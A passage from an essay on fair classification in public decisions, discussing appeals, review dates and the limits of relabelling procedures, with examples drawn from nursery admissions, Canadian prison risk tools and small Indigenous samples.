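With that record, later users wouldn't mistake the labels for facts about need, and anyone who agreed with the two dissenters could restore the old labels.

Finally, analysts should allow appeals and set a date for a review. A parent may say the clerk recorded the wrong number of adults, or may accept the record and object to the rule. Staff can settle the first complaint, but the second has to reach the body that chose the rule. The original nursery software could show how a different answer would change the result, so a clerk could tell a parent whether family form had affected it. Without an effective way to appeal, an objection to a rule can go unresolved for years. Ewert first complained about the prison service's tools almost two decades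 before the Supreme Court's ruling, and the court found that the grievance system hadn't worked for him.

### Where the procedure fails

Before relabelling, the analyst should exclude any standard that denies a group's basic rights, even if most people support it. If a community thought that the children of unmarried mothers deserved no nursery places, counting the changes would present that view as one reasonable option among several. But people disagree about which rights are basic. Many supporters of same-sex couples thought that marriage was a basic right when US federal law still didn't recognise same-sex marriages. The procedure can't settle that disagreement, so a court or legislature has to, and it may decide wrongly.

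There may also be no institution that both sides accept. In Canada, the state that removed Indigenous children from their families also runs the prisons, writes the law and appoints the judges. An Indigenous community could reasonably refuse to treat another government committee as neutral, even if the community had some seats on it. Controlling its own data would give the community more power than being consulted would, but the parole board would still have to make one decision about each prisoner. If the board goes ahead without an agreed standard, it should say so publicly and let people challenge the decision.

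Replacing the feature can fail too, because A's clerk cares about having a second parent for its own sake, and a question about childcare hours doesn't measure that. The authority can decide that nursery admissions should ignore her concern, but it shouldn't tell her that better data have proved her wrong.

Counting gains and losses is also unreliable for small groups. Giguère and colleagues had to leave women out of their study because the records included too few Indigenous women for a meaningful comparison. A nursery with four foster families among its applicants would have the same problem. The four who apply next year could give the opposite result, so the committee would learn more by talking to the families.
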